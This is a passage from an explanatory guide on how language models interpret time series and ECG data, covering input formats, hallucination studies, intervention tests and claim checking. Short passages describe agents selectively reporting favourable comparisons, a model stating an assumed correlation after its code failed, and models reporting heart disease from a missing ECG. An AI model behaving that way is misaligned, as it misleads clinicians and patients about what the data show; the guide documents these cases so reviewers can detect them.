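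*CARE-ECG* (2026) reports far lower hallucination rates of 5–6% for its own GPT-4-based system and 10–12% for a rival ECG assistant that also uses GPT-4. GPT-4 is much older than the models Gao and colleagues tested, so the difference must come largely from the tasks, the supporting software and the definition of a hallucination. Any hallucination rate quoted for ECG reports should therefore come with an explanation of how the researchers counted.

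### Criteria that the recording cannot confirm

Developers often try to prevent hallucination with retrieval, in which software searches a library for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026) tested whether this works in ECG reports. Of the 47 short cards in its library, 14 stated criteria that software could check against the patient's ECG measurements, such as a QRS duration of at least 120 ms. The other 33 covered matters that those measurements could not settle, such as potassium levels or troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

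GPT-4.1 mini wrote reports on 1,083 patients with this library, and 46.8% of the reports applied at least one criterion that the measurements contradicted or could not test. Of its 647 unsupported uses of a criterion, the measurements contradicted 8 and could not test the other 639. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the share of reports was 65.4%, and the measurements contradicted 211 of its 1,091 unsupported uses.

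Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that the library made these failures more likely. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell to 13.8% when it was given only the 14 testable cards. In a fairer comparison, which used identical instructions, the rate was 17.4% without the cards and 31.1% with the full library. Putting a cardiology textbook in the prompt can therefore make the problem worse, because a passage may be true and relevant to the diagnosis but not describe the patient.

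A simple program then compared each criterion with the measurements and deleted the unsupported ones. It kept 268 of the 269 uses of criteria that a second, independent measurement program supported. It did not change the diagnoses, so the share of reports naming a category of diagnosis missing from the expert labels stayed at 23.0%, by the more accurate of two counts. Even a criterion that matched the measurements did not guarantee the diagnosis. Among the criteria that passed and had a matching entry in the cardiologists' coding system, the cardiologists had recorded that finding in only 27.5% of cases.

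### Why physiological signals invite hallucination

Han and colleagues attribute hallucination in this field to a gap between continuous signals and language. Before a language model can process an ECG, software has to turn it into a chart, a list of summary figures, a string of tokens or an encoder's output. Each conversion can discard the shape of a wave, the timing of events, the relation between leads or signs that the recording is poor. The model still writes a complete report, filling in what is missing with whatever usually appears in such reports.

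An average heart rate doesn't show whether the rhythm is regular. Suppose one patient's heart beats at intervals of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 seconds and another's at 0.55, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.9. Both average 0.8 seconds, or 75 beats per minute, but the second rhythm is irregular, which is a main sign of atrial fibrillation. If the prompt contains only "heart rate 75", a model's claim that the rhythm is regular is a guess for both patients, and it is wrong for the second.

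But lost information is only part of the explanation. In Gao and colleagues' test, LuminaECG recognized the first patient's atrial fibrillation from a chart of the ECG, so the chart contained the necessary detail and the larger models had failed to use it.

Han and colleagues recommend that model-written reports separate observations of the signal, possible interpretations and conclusions. Readers could then more easily check the observations against the recording. They also recommend retrieval, but warn that retrieving irrelevant or mismatched cases can cause further hallucinations, which is consistent with Irankhah and colleagues' findings.

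### False alarms and false reassurance

Fowler's F was a false alarm that frightened him and took up his doctor's time. His doctor later ordered a blood test that neither chatbot had suggested, and MedCity News asks whether he needed it or the doctor only wanted to ease his worry. The opposite error is false reassurance, in which a model reports that an ill person is healthy. In Gao and colleagues' second case, for example, Qwen and Claude both missed the old heart attack and labelled the ECG normal.

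The balance between the two depends on who uses the tool. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 90% of people who have a heart condition and for 10% of those who don't.

| Per 1,000 people | Smartwatch owners, 20 of them ill | Emergency patients, 200 of them ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| False reassurances | 2 | 20 |

Among the smartwatch owners, about five alarms in six are false. In the emergency department most alarms are correct, but the same model misses ten times as many sick people. A developer who reports a single accuracy figure hides this difference.

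People are also more likely to discover a false alarm than a false reassurance. An alarm usually leads to a second look, as Fowler's did, but people tend to stop looking once they are reassured. A hospital that reviews only the cases its model flags will therefore never see the cases the model missed.

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models' daily summaries mentioned abnormal events in data from sensors in the homes of people with dementia. It used fixed limits, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90, to identify these events on each of 100 patient-days. When four small open models received the raw readings as text, three mentioned none of the events and the fourth mentioned 2.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, mentioning 45.7% when given charts with the limits drawn on them.

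Under the strict scoring, a summary had to name the vital sign and call it abnormal, so "heart rate averaged 104" would not have counted. A nurse who relied on the summaries would still have missed most of the events, with no sign in the text that anything had been left out. When given the raw readings, Llama 3 8B mentioned none of the events, yet the model that graded the writing gave it 4 out of 5 for clarity. Such omissions can put a patient at the same risk as a false statement that all readings were normal, although they are not hallucinations.

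### Where US regulation begins

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Wellness software is excluded if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. Clinical decision support is excluded if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can review the basis for them and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

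The exemption for decision support excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals such as an ECG. A model that summarizes a patient's written notes for a cardiologist might qualify, but one that interprets the same patient's ECG does not, however well it explains its reasoning. The exemption applies only to recommendations for professionals, so it does not cover advice to patients.

A chatbot that tells a smartwatch owner how far he walked last month fits the wellness exemption. A grade for cardiovascular health is harder to classify, since it resembles a fitness score but implies a judgment about disease. In January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency should "get out of the way as a regulator" to promote AI innovation, but he objected to products that make "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review. OpenAI and Anthropic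 say their health products only provide information.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover ChatGPT Health because OpenAI is not a healthcare provider. OpenAI promises to encrypt health data and keep them out of training, but HIPAA does not require it to. A hospital or insurer considering recommending such a product should ask the maker how it tested the product's statements about numerical data, because the FDA may never have reviewed them.

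## Choosing how the model receives the numbers

A ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 500 readings a second is a file of 60,000 numbers. A developer has to choose how to present them to a language model. The prompt can contain the digits, a coarser set of symbols, the output of a trained encoder or a chart. The model can also write programs that read the file. Users often don't know which method a product uses, but reviewers need to know because the format limits what the model could have read. For example, if one pixel of a chart covers a dollar, no model can read a price from it to the cent.

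Kong and colleagues compared the four formats that give the model the series itself and found that none was clearly best. Digits preserve exact values but work badly for long series, and symbols lose precision. Encoders handle long series well but are hard to audit, while images show the overall shape but lose fine detail. The paper illustrates these points with single worked examples, so measurements by other researchers are a better guide to the size of each effect.

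### Numbers as text

The simplest method is to paste the readings into the prompt. This keeps every digit, but the model receives tokens rather than quantities. A tokenizer that groups up to three digits splits 1,024.37 into "1", ",", "024", "." and "37". Without the thousands comma, it produces "102", "4", "." and "37". If a price rises from 998.50 to 1024.37, its first token falls from 998 to 102, and the model has to infer each token's value from its neighbours. In a comma-separated list, 1,024.37 can also be misread as two readings, 1 and 24.37. One dated reading per line, without thousands commas, is easier for both the sender and the reviewer.

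Length is the larger problem. At about four tokens per reading, the ECG would take up 240,000 tokens. Some current models accept that much text, but they may not use all of it equally well. Kong and colleagues report that performance falls quickly as a series gets longer, probably because models overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

Their own example does not show this. They asked GPT-5.2 to forecast twelve hours of taxi demand, once from four days of hourly counts and once from one day. In the two busiest hours, when actual demand was 73 and 76, the model forecast 67 and 67 from four days but only 58 and 61 from one. The forecast from four days was therefore closer at the peak, but it was slightly worse overall, with an average error of 7.3 compared with 6.8. Even the longer prompt contained only 96 readings. The *CaTS-Bench* results described earlier are stronger evidence,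 since two older models gave the right average far less often for longer series.

A reviewer can check a quoted reading by searching the prompt for its date and value. An average or a trend doesn't appear in the prompt, so the reviewer has to recalculate it.

### Discretised tokens

Some systems replace each reading with a symbol from a fixed set. Suppose a developer divides heart rates from 40 to 200 into 32 bins, each five beats wide. Readings of 70 and 74 both fall into the seventh bin, and 75 falls into the eighth. A rise from 70 to 74 disappears, while a rise from 74 to 75 appears as a change of one full bin. If the software puts everything above the range into the top bin, a dangerous rate of 230 gets the same symbol as 198.

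Converting readings to symbols preserves the order of events and the large movements, and each reading takes up one token instead of about four. According to Kong and colleagues, symbols also make patterns over time easier for a model to learn. But many systems rescale a series before assigning symbols, so a $5 share and a $500 share may produce identical sequences. Unless the developer supplies the scale separately, any price in the model's answer is a guess.

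Giving a model several series at once creates further problems. In an ECG, similar symbols appear on different leads, and the model may attribute a wave to the wrong lead or compare values from different moments as if they were simultaneous.

A reviewer needs the bin edges and the scale to check a statement. If each bin spans five beats per minute, a move to the next bin could mean a rise of anywhere from a fraction of a beat per minute to almost ten. The statement "heart rate rose by three beats per minute" may be true, but the model could not have learned it from the symbols.

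### A learned encoder

An encoder is a neural network that converts a series into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. *Towards Time-Series Reasoning with LLMs* (Chow, Gardiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design. Software first puts the series on a standard scale and writes its original mean and variance into the prompt as text. It then cuts the series into short patches of equal length. The encoder converts each patch into an embedding, taking the other patches into account, and a final layer resizes the embedding to match the model's word embeddings. The language model receives the patch embeddings alongside the words of the question.

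The details an encoder preserves depend on its training. Chow and colleagues trained theirs on multiple-choice questions about artificial series, then on writing captions for artificial and real ones. An encoder that learned mainly to represent slopes and cycles could drop a single odd reading, and inspecting the embeddings would not reveal the omission.

To test what their encoder preserved, they had a small model, Mistral 7B, use it to caption time series. GPT-4o then had to choose, from the caption alone, which of four scenarios had most likely produced the series. It was right 38.7% of the time with these captions, 27.2% when Mistral 7B had written the captions from digits, and 45.5% when GPT-4o had written them from charts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Among these models, all now old, the encoder helped a small one that could hardly read digits, but a stronger one with an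 ordinary chart did better.

A reviewer can't trace a statement such as "the rhythm became irregular after four seconds" to specific readings, because the model received embeddings instead. The reviewer can only recalculate from the original file or, as the next section explains, alter the file and see whether the answer changes. If someone must justify each statement, an encoder is a poor choice unless other software measures the same quantities.

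### A plotted image

A chart takes up the same space in the prompt whether it shows a hundred readings or a million, but detail can be lost when software draws it. If 10,000 heart-rate readings go into a chart 800 pixels wide, each column of pixels represents 12.5 readings. Suppose one reading jumps from 72 to 138. If the software keeps one reading per column, the spike has about a 92% chance of vanishing. If it averages each column, the spike shrinks to about 77. If it draws every reading, the spike appears as a line one pixel wide, which may disappear when other software shrinks the image for the model.

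A chart's height limits precision in the same way. On a chart 400 pixels high that covers prices from $50 to $450, each pixel represents a dollar. If a model reports a close of $187.43 from that chart, either the cents came from a printed label or the model invented them.

Larger charts help models read time series. When Chow and colleagues gave GPT-4o the series themselves instead of captions, it chose the right scenario 44.1% of the time from digits, 41.0% from a small, flat chart and 60.9% from a large one, compared with 66.1% for people. Gwiazda and colleagues found a similar effect with heart-rhythm recordings. GPT-4o answered 31.0% of questions correctly at low resolution, 41.6% at twice that resolution and 44.2% at four times. It scored 40.1% with the same recordings as text, three fewer correct answers out of 197 than at the middle resolution. The advantage of images therefore depends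 on the question and the quality of the chart.

More recent models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without code or other tools, on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in the image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Reading a chart also requires judging positions and sometimes counting.

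These figures are not error rates for charts. Only 28 of the questions were about charts, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. More than half of the questions included an image, so visual errors were bound to be common.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning does little to improve how models read images. They counted a task as passed only if a model correctly answered four versions of it, four times each. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. On the chart questions, the average gain across the 18 models was five points. If a model misreads a chart, giving it a larger or cropped version will probably help more than telling it to think harder.

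The mistakes are also easy to miss. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt in 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Recent models look weaker on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a broader test of visual perception that includes GPT-6 Astra. The best score there for recognizing text in images was 45.3%. The test is not about charts, but a model that misreads an axis label can get every value on that axis wrong.

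To trace a statement back to an image, a reviewer needs the exact image the model received. A chart redrawn later at a higher resolution may show a spike that was not visible in the original.

### Code that the model writes and runs

The series can stay in a file while the model analyzes it with code. The model receives the question and a description of the data, such as the column names, and writes a short program. Software runs the program and returns the output, and the model then either answers or writes another program. The programs can use every reading at full precision, and the length of the series hardly matters. But the model receives only what its programs print, so it can miss anything they don't check for.

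The best-known test with wearable data is in *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA). PHIA repeatedly plans, runs a program or searches the web, and reads the result. The test had 4,000 questions with definite answers, such as "On how many of the last seven days did I exceed 5,000 steps?" The questions covered four artificial users modelled on real wearers, each with about a month of daily records.

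PHIA, which runs on Gemini Ultra 1.0, answered 84% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 74% when it could write only one program and 22% when it had to read the data as a table of text. A current model would probably be much better at reading a month of daily figures, but the comparison shows how much code can improve accuracy with the same model. Letting the model write more than one program also made its code more reliable. Among responses that used code, 19% of PHIA's contained a program that raised an error, compared with 40% for the single-program version.

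In a broader comparison, *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found smaller gains. They gave two open models multiple-choice questions about trends, cycles, anomalies and other properties of a series. The models received the digits, access to the data through code, or both.

| Test and model | Digits only | Code only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
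| TimeSeriesExam (746 questions), gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam (746 questions), Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU (2,000 questions), gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Having both the digits and code worked best every time. Code alone hurt Qwen, which is weaker at programming. Part of gpt-oss-120b's deficit with digits came from the length limit, which cut off 26.8% of its answers on TimeSeriesExam, compared with 4.2% when it used code.

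The best format also varied with the question. Code raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 15.0% to 27.5% on volatility and from 28.0% to 46.0% on stationarity, which is whether a series' average and variability stay constant over time. Digits were better for finding outliers (74.0% compared with 64.8%) and abrupt shifts (52.0% compared with 44.0%), probably because a program measures only what the model wrote it to measure, while a model reading the digits can notice an odd value by chance.

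*TimeSage-MT* tests models in longer conversations about real data from eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Models scored higher when they wrote code than when they answered directly, on every measure and at every level of difficulty. The overall gap is somewhat inflated because one measure was code correctness, on which models that wrote no code scored zero. Even with code, the six models tested scored only 35 to 40 out of 100 overall. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79 for code correctness but 35 for the quality of its analysis.

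Code is also the easiest method to audit, because a reviewer can rerun the program on the same file and compare its output with the number in the report. *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a direct answer exposes little intermediate evidence, while a chain of steps lets a reader check each one, though an early mistake can carry through to the end.

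### What code does not cure

A program can run without error and still measure the wrong thing. In one example from Rechtorík and colleagues, the model had to describe how the period of a square wave, a series that jumps between a high and a low level, changed over time. It wrote a program to count how often the values changed sign, but a square wave can continue without changing sign, for example by jumping between 2 and 5. In the second half of the series every value was positive, so the program found no sign changes and the model wrongly concluded that the wave had stopped.

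A language model used to grade the answers classified 24% of the code-only answers as using a wrong method within a suitable general approach, compared with 7% of the answers based on digits. But the models picked an altogether unsuitable approach less often with code (10% of answers) than without it (33%), so code did not make them worse at choosing methods overall. These rates are rough because the grader was checked against human labels on only 36 answers, and the two people who labelled them agreed only moderately with each other. The grader matched the human labels 90% of the time.

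Using the wrong column is harder to notice than using one that doesn't exist, which stops the program with an error. A program that uses share prices not adjusted for splits runs normally and may return the false price crash described earlier. Seven data scientists rated the programs in PHIA's tests, and their ratings showed no significant difference between PHIA and the single-program version in choosing the right columns or period. Giving a model more attempts may fix the errors that stop its programs without fixing these choices.

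Missing readings can also distort a program's results without warning. In an example published by Merrill and colleagues, a user asks how to feel more awake, and PHIA reports average sleep of 446 minutes and less than seven hours on 30% of nights. The program calculated that percentage by dividing the number of short nights by the number of rows in the table. In pandas, the Python library it used, a missing reading does not count as a short night, but its row still counts toward the total. If the table had 30 rows, with ten missing readings and nine readings under seven hours, the program would report 30%, although the person slept too little on nine of the 20 recorded nights, or 45%. The average leaves out the missing nights, so the two figures would describe different sets of nights. The problem arises only if the table keeps rows for nights without a reading, which a reviewer can check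 by counting those rows.

An agent can mislead readers through selective reporting even when every program it runs is correct. For example, an agent looking at glucose readings might compare weekdays with weekends, mornings with evenings and this month with last month, then report only the comparison that showed a difference. The reader does not learn that the other two showed no difference. The later section on chance explains how much this weakens a finding. To detect selective reporting, a reviewer needs a log of every program the agent ran, including those whose results it left out.

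Finally, the written answer can differ from the computed result. Rechtorík and colleagues describe a case in which every attempt to calculate a correlation ended in a syntax error. The model wrote, "I'll assume that the correlation is positive", and gave that as its answer. In the code-only setup, about 6% of answers did not rely on code, and 42.0% of those were correct, not much better than guessing. The grader also found that the models misinterpreted their evidence in about a third of the answers in this setup.

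By contrast, it found almost no invented numbers, but multiple-choice questions leave far less room for them than a written report does. The reviewer should match each figure in the text to a line of output, then check that the words around it describe what the program calculated. No one can verify "Average sleep was 446 minutes" without knowing the period and the number of recorded nights.

### A format for each type of question

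For most questions, the model should be able to run code on the full file and see some of the data directly, as digits or a chart. The results by Rechtorík and colleagues support adding digits. They did not test charts, but a chart gives the model a similar chance to detect what its programs missed.

| Question | What to give the model | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What are the average, change or count? | Code with access to the full file | The program, its output and the number of missing readings |
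| What happened in a few readings, such as a week of closing prices? | Digits, with one dated reading per line | The prompt |
| Has volatility changed? | Code, with the method and the period stated in the question | The method, the period and the log of all programs |
| Was there a brief spike or a sudden shift? | Code that scans every reading, then the digits around each suspicious point | The threshold and the extracted readings |
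| What is the overall shape of a long series? | A large chart, with code for any number in the answer | The exact image and the program |
| Is a wave in an ECG abnormal? | Enlarged charts and measurements from dedicated ECG software | The images, the measurements and a clinician's reading |
| Why did the series change? | Code for the size and timing of the change, plus dated outside evidence | The evidence, since no format can make the series reveal its cause |

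Some products pass the series to the model only as discretised tokens or through an encoder. Anyone who relies on such a product should run the same series through an ordinary program and investigate any figures that differ.

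## Testing whether the answer depends on the data

A model that receives the whole series in a suitable format may still answer without using it. Suppose a tester gives a model a week of hourly July temperatures from Madrid and asks whether the temperature usually peaks at 5 a.m., 9 a.m., 5 p.m. or 11 p.m. The model could pick 5 p.m. from general knowledge alone, so the tester can't tell from that answer whether it used the numbers. To find out, the tester has to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

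### How a question can give away its answer

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, found that models could answer most of their test questions without seeing the time series. They had GPT-4 invent scenarios, write programs that generated a series for each, and write questions with four options. When they removed the series and left only details such as units and dates, four models still answered between 78% and 93% of the questions correctly. Restoring the series made almost no difference, with GPT-4 scoring 92.6% without it and 92.3% with it.

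For a harder test, Merrill and colleagues used questions comparing two series. They discarded almost half of these questions because GPT-3.5 could answer them without seeing either series. Three of the four models fell to between 25% and 30%, close to guessing. GPT-4, which had written the questions, scored 51.3% without the series and 52.7% with them. The researchers then edited 144 questions by hand, adding a wrong option with numbers close to the right ones, and GPT-4 dropped to 28.4% with or without the data. People who saw charts of the series scored 67.0% before the edits and 61.7% after them, so the series contained useful information.

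These models are old, but newer tests can leak answers in the same way. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing questions about real series. Guessing would score 37.5%. When a model wrote the questions in one step, accuracy without the series was about 57%. It fell to 44% when the model first described the series and later checked its questions, and to 35% when experts also reviewed them. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score should therefore check what the same model scores without the data.

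In finance, a model may also answer from memory instead of from the data. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested models' memory with 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The average score on share prices was 85%, with full credit for answers within 1% and half credit within 3%. The small Llama 2 models described earlier recalled no prices exactly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that memory also inflates apparent forecasting skill. Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts were more informative for periods it seemed to have memorized, but this advantage disappeared in 2024, after its training data ended.

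A tester can rule out most answers recalled from training data by using prices from after the model's training period. The tester can also remove the company's name and the dates, then multiply every price by a constant such as 1.37. This changes all the prices but none of the percentage movements, so a model that reads the data should describe the same pattern.

### The intervention test step by step

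An intervention test changes or removes the series but keeps the question the same. Chen and colleagues used six changes, each of which destroys different information.

| Change | What remains | What it destroys | What a sound system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the readings | The values, and so their average, minimum and maximum | Their order, and so any trend, cycle or date of an event | Keep its answer about the average, but stop reporting the old trend |
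| Flatten the series to its average | The approximate level | All movement | Report no trend, cycle or volatility |
| Replace it with random noise | The approximate average and spread | The actual values and their order | Drop the old pattern and report the new minimum and maximum |
| Swap in a similar series from another case | A realistic series of the same kind | The link to the original case | Describe the new series |
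| Remove the series | The question and its context | All the readings | Say that the data are missing |
| Set every reading to zero | The length and the number of series | The level and all movement | Report zeros, and question them if they are impossible |

The procedure needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Save the exact prompt and data file, then run them several times unchanged. Some answers vary on their own, as ChatGPT's grades for Fowler's heart did, and the effect of a changed series has to stand out from that variation.
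2. Change the readings, but keep the question, the answer options, their order and the background information. If the prompt includes an average or another figure calculated from the series, update that too, or the model can still copy the old one.
3. Calculate the correct answer for the changed series before looking at the response.
4. Record whether the response matches the new answer, the old one or neither.
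5. Repeat this with enough questions to see a pattern, and count how often the system gives each possible answer.

If a product analyzes data by running code, the tester should change the file that the code reads. The tester can check the log to see whether the code opened the file.

### What happened to four time-series models

Chen and colleagues applied the six changes to four time-series language models: TimeOmni-1, ChatTS, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL. The 2,600 questions came from existing benchmarks and covered forecasting, anomaly detection, pattern recognition, comparisons between series, causal diagnosis and choosing an action. Each model received the series in its usual way, as text for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA, through an encoder for ChatTS and as an image for TimeOmni-VL.

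The results for pattern recognition show why a tester should compare individual answers as well as overall scores.

| System | Accuracy with the series | Accuracy without it | Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS | 59.9% | 59.2% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4% | 58.9% | 48.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 24.1% | 16.3% |
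| Time-MQA | 55.1% | 44.0% | 34.7% | 17.6% | 11.9% |

Removing the series changed about 30% of ChatTS's answers but barely changed its score, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The data influenced the answers without making them much more accurate.

The series helped more with some other tasks, such as choosing an action, where removing the data cut TimeOmni-VL's score from 49.7% to 27.4% and TimeOmni-1's from 43.4% to 21.1%.

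In anomaly detection, 54.4% of the 285 series were anomalous. Without the data, ChatTS labeled every series anomalous and scored 54.4%, while the other three systems labeled every series normal and scored 45.6%. Neither score reflects any ability to tell the cases apart. With the data, ChatTS scored 62.5%, only about eight points better than always answering "anomalous".

Surprisingly, flattening the history *improved* forecasts on average for all three systems that produced usable ones. TimeOmni-1's forecast error, measured relative to the size of past movements, fell from 1.74 to 1.32. Nearly all the forecasts had moved closer to the historical average, which is often a safe guess. For example, suppose a glucose series runs 90, 110, 90, 110 and the next reading is 105. A model that invents an upward trend and forecasts 130 is off by 25. If the tester flattens the history to 100 and the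 model forecasts 100, the error is 5, even though the flattened history contains no information about how glucose moves.

### An altered series may have a new correct answer

ChatTS scored 23.8% on pattern recognition when given flattened series, compared with 59.2% when given no series at all. Chen and colleagues marked the answers against the original key, so the low score may not mean that ChatTS misread the data. If the original series had a cycle and the flattened one does not, a system that correctly reports no cycle is marked wrong.

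A small example shows how misleading the old key can be. Patient A's heart rate readings are 60, 64, 70 and 62, and patient B's are 71, 73, 72 and 76. The question is which patient's heart rate had the larger range (maximum minus minimum), and the allowed answers are "A", "B", "equal" and "cannot tell".

| Condition | Patient A (range) | Patient B (range) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, 64, 70, 62 (10) | 71, 73, 72, 76 (5) | A |
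| Shuffled | 70, 60, 62, 64 (10) | 73, 76, 71, 72 (5) | A |
| Noise | 66, 61, 63, 67 (6) | 72, 75, 71, 74 (4) | A |
| Flattened | 64, 64, 64, 64 (0) | 73, 73, 73, 73 (0) | Equal |
| Swapped | 80, 82, 81, 81 (2) | 66, 75, 70, 69 (9) | B |
| Zeroed | 0, 0, 0, 0 (0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (0) | Equal |
| Removed | None | None | Cannot tell |

A system that ignores the data and always answers "A" scores seven out of seven against the original answer key, while one that reads every series correctly scores three. Recalculating the answers in the key reverses the two scores.

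Chen and colleagues recalculated the answers to comparison questions wherever the altered series allowed an exact one. ChatTS's accuracy on these questions rose from 30.5% to 68.0%, and the other three systems gained 16 to 35 points. In the 327 cases where the correct answer had changed, ChatTS gave the new answer 83% of the time and the old one 6%. Time-MQA did worse, at 51% and 18%.

Even these figures make the systems look better than they are, because 233 of the 327 cases came from flattening or zeroing, which often makes two series obviously equal. Swapping in real series is a harder test. In the 67 swaps that changed the correct answer, ChatTS gave the new answer 67% of the time and Time-MQA 45%. Time-MQA still gave the old answer in 27% of these cases, though some of those may be ordinary errors that matched it by chance.

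### Evidence from larger models

The four systems build on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Leading commercial models are far more capable, so these rates are weak evidence of how they would perform. Researchers have run similar tests on larger models, though not on the newest ones.

*FactoryBench* (Merzouki, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2026) includes an early test of GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large 3 on 400 questions about industrial robots' sensor data. The researchers replaced each series with a random walk that started at the same value. On questions about what would have happened if a fault had occurred, all four models' scores, corrected for guessing, fell by 8 to 18 points, to about chance or below, so the models had evidently been using the data. On questions about the robot's current state, the scores barely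 changed. Merzouki and colleagues suggest that the wording and some remaining labels gave those answers away, but all four models had scored near or below chance with the real data, so their scores had little room to fall.

GPT-5.1 earned almost all its points for diagnosing faults by recognizing that healthy robots had none. When random walks replaced the healthy robots' data, it reported faults, which the researchers call hallucinations, and its score fell to zero. The score fell partly because the answers were still graded against the original key, which labels these robots healthy. A random walk is not a record of a healthy robot, so "something is wrong" may be a fair reading of it, but naming a specific fault would still be unsupported.

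The broadest evidence on removing the data comes from images and video. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the images could keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

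The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose an ECG 200 times, without ever supplying one. The model sometimes flagged the missing ECG or declined to diagnose, but it often reported disease, including a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report with no sign that the recording was missing.

Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt acknowledged the missing image and told it to guess. A tester should therefore leave the data out without comment, as happens when an upload fails. Chen and colleagues put a note in the text prompts to mark where they had omitted the series. The note may explain part of the drop in pattern recognition for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA, the two systems that read series as text.

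### Why removing the data is not enough

In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) show why a tester should swap the data as well as remove them. They gave four models the written records of emergency patients and asked whether each patient would need intensive care. The models also received the patient's own ECG, the ECG of a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. One model, MedGemma, did better with the patient's own ECG than with none, but no better than with the other patient's ECG. A removal test alone would have suggested that it used the recording.

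A common form of fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 74.7%. But the model scored about the same when given the wrong ECG (73.8%) or none (74.7%). A second training method taught it to favour the correct answer when it had the right ECG. It then scored 70.6% with the right ECG and 54.1% with the wrong one, so its answers depended more on the ECG but were less accurate than with the first method.

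A hospital that wants only the prediction might reasonably choose the more accurate version, since the written records may already contain most of the useful information. It should not accept an explanation that attributes the prediction to the ECG, because the prediction hardly depends on it. The same caution applies to any test where the accompanying text already answers the question. An unchanged answer shows that the model ignored the series only if the new series should have changed the answer.

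### A changed answer can still be wrong

A sound reading must depend on the data, but an answer that depends on the data can still be wrong. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model changed its answers when the image changed, but the changes did not follow the correct labels. Four others used the image, yet they repeated about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label.

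A model can also calculate the right numbers and then give an answer that contradicts them. In one case from Chen and colleagues (discussed in the next section), TimeOmni-1 was asked which of two series had the larger range. It correctly calculated ranges of 14 and about 7.29, then answered that the second series had the larger range.

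## Checking each statement against the data

A model can use the data and still misdescribe them, as TimeOmni-1 did with its two ranges. The most reliable way to find such mistakes is to check the statements one at a time. Most of the work is arithmetic that a spreadsheet can do, but deciding exactly what each statement means is harder.

### The procedure

1. Split the text into single claims. If one part of a sentence could be true while another is false, treat them as separate claims. "The share fell 8% on Thursday because of weak earnings" contains three: the share fell by 8%, the company reported weak earnings, and the earnings caused the fall.
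2. Write down the variable, unit and period of each claim before looking up any number.
3. Choose the calculation that would settle the claim, or note that the available data can't settle it.
4. Set a tolerance before calculating.
5. Run the calculation on the original data, not on figures quoted in the report.
6. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and keep the calculation with the label.

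Searching the data for a number cannot replace the second step, because the number may appear there but refer to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents and compared them with the files from the agents' experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a value appeared somewhere would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. Li and Liu's comparison of amounts with the source text, described earlier, has the same limit, since it can catch invented figures but not misplaced ones.

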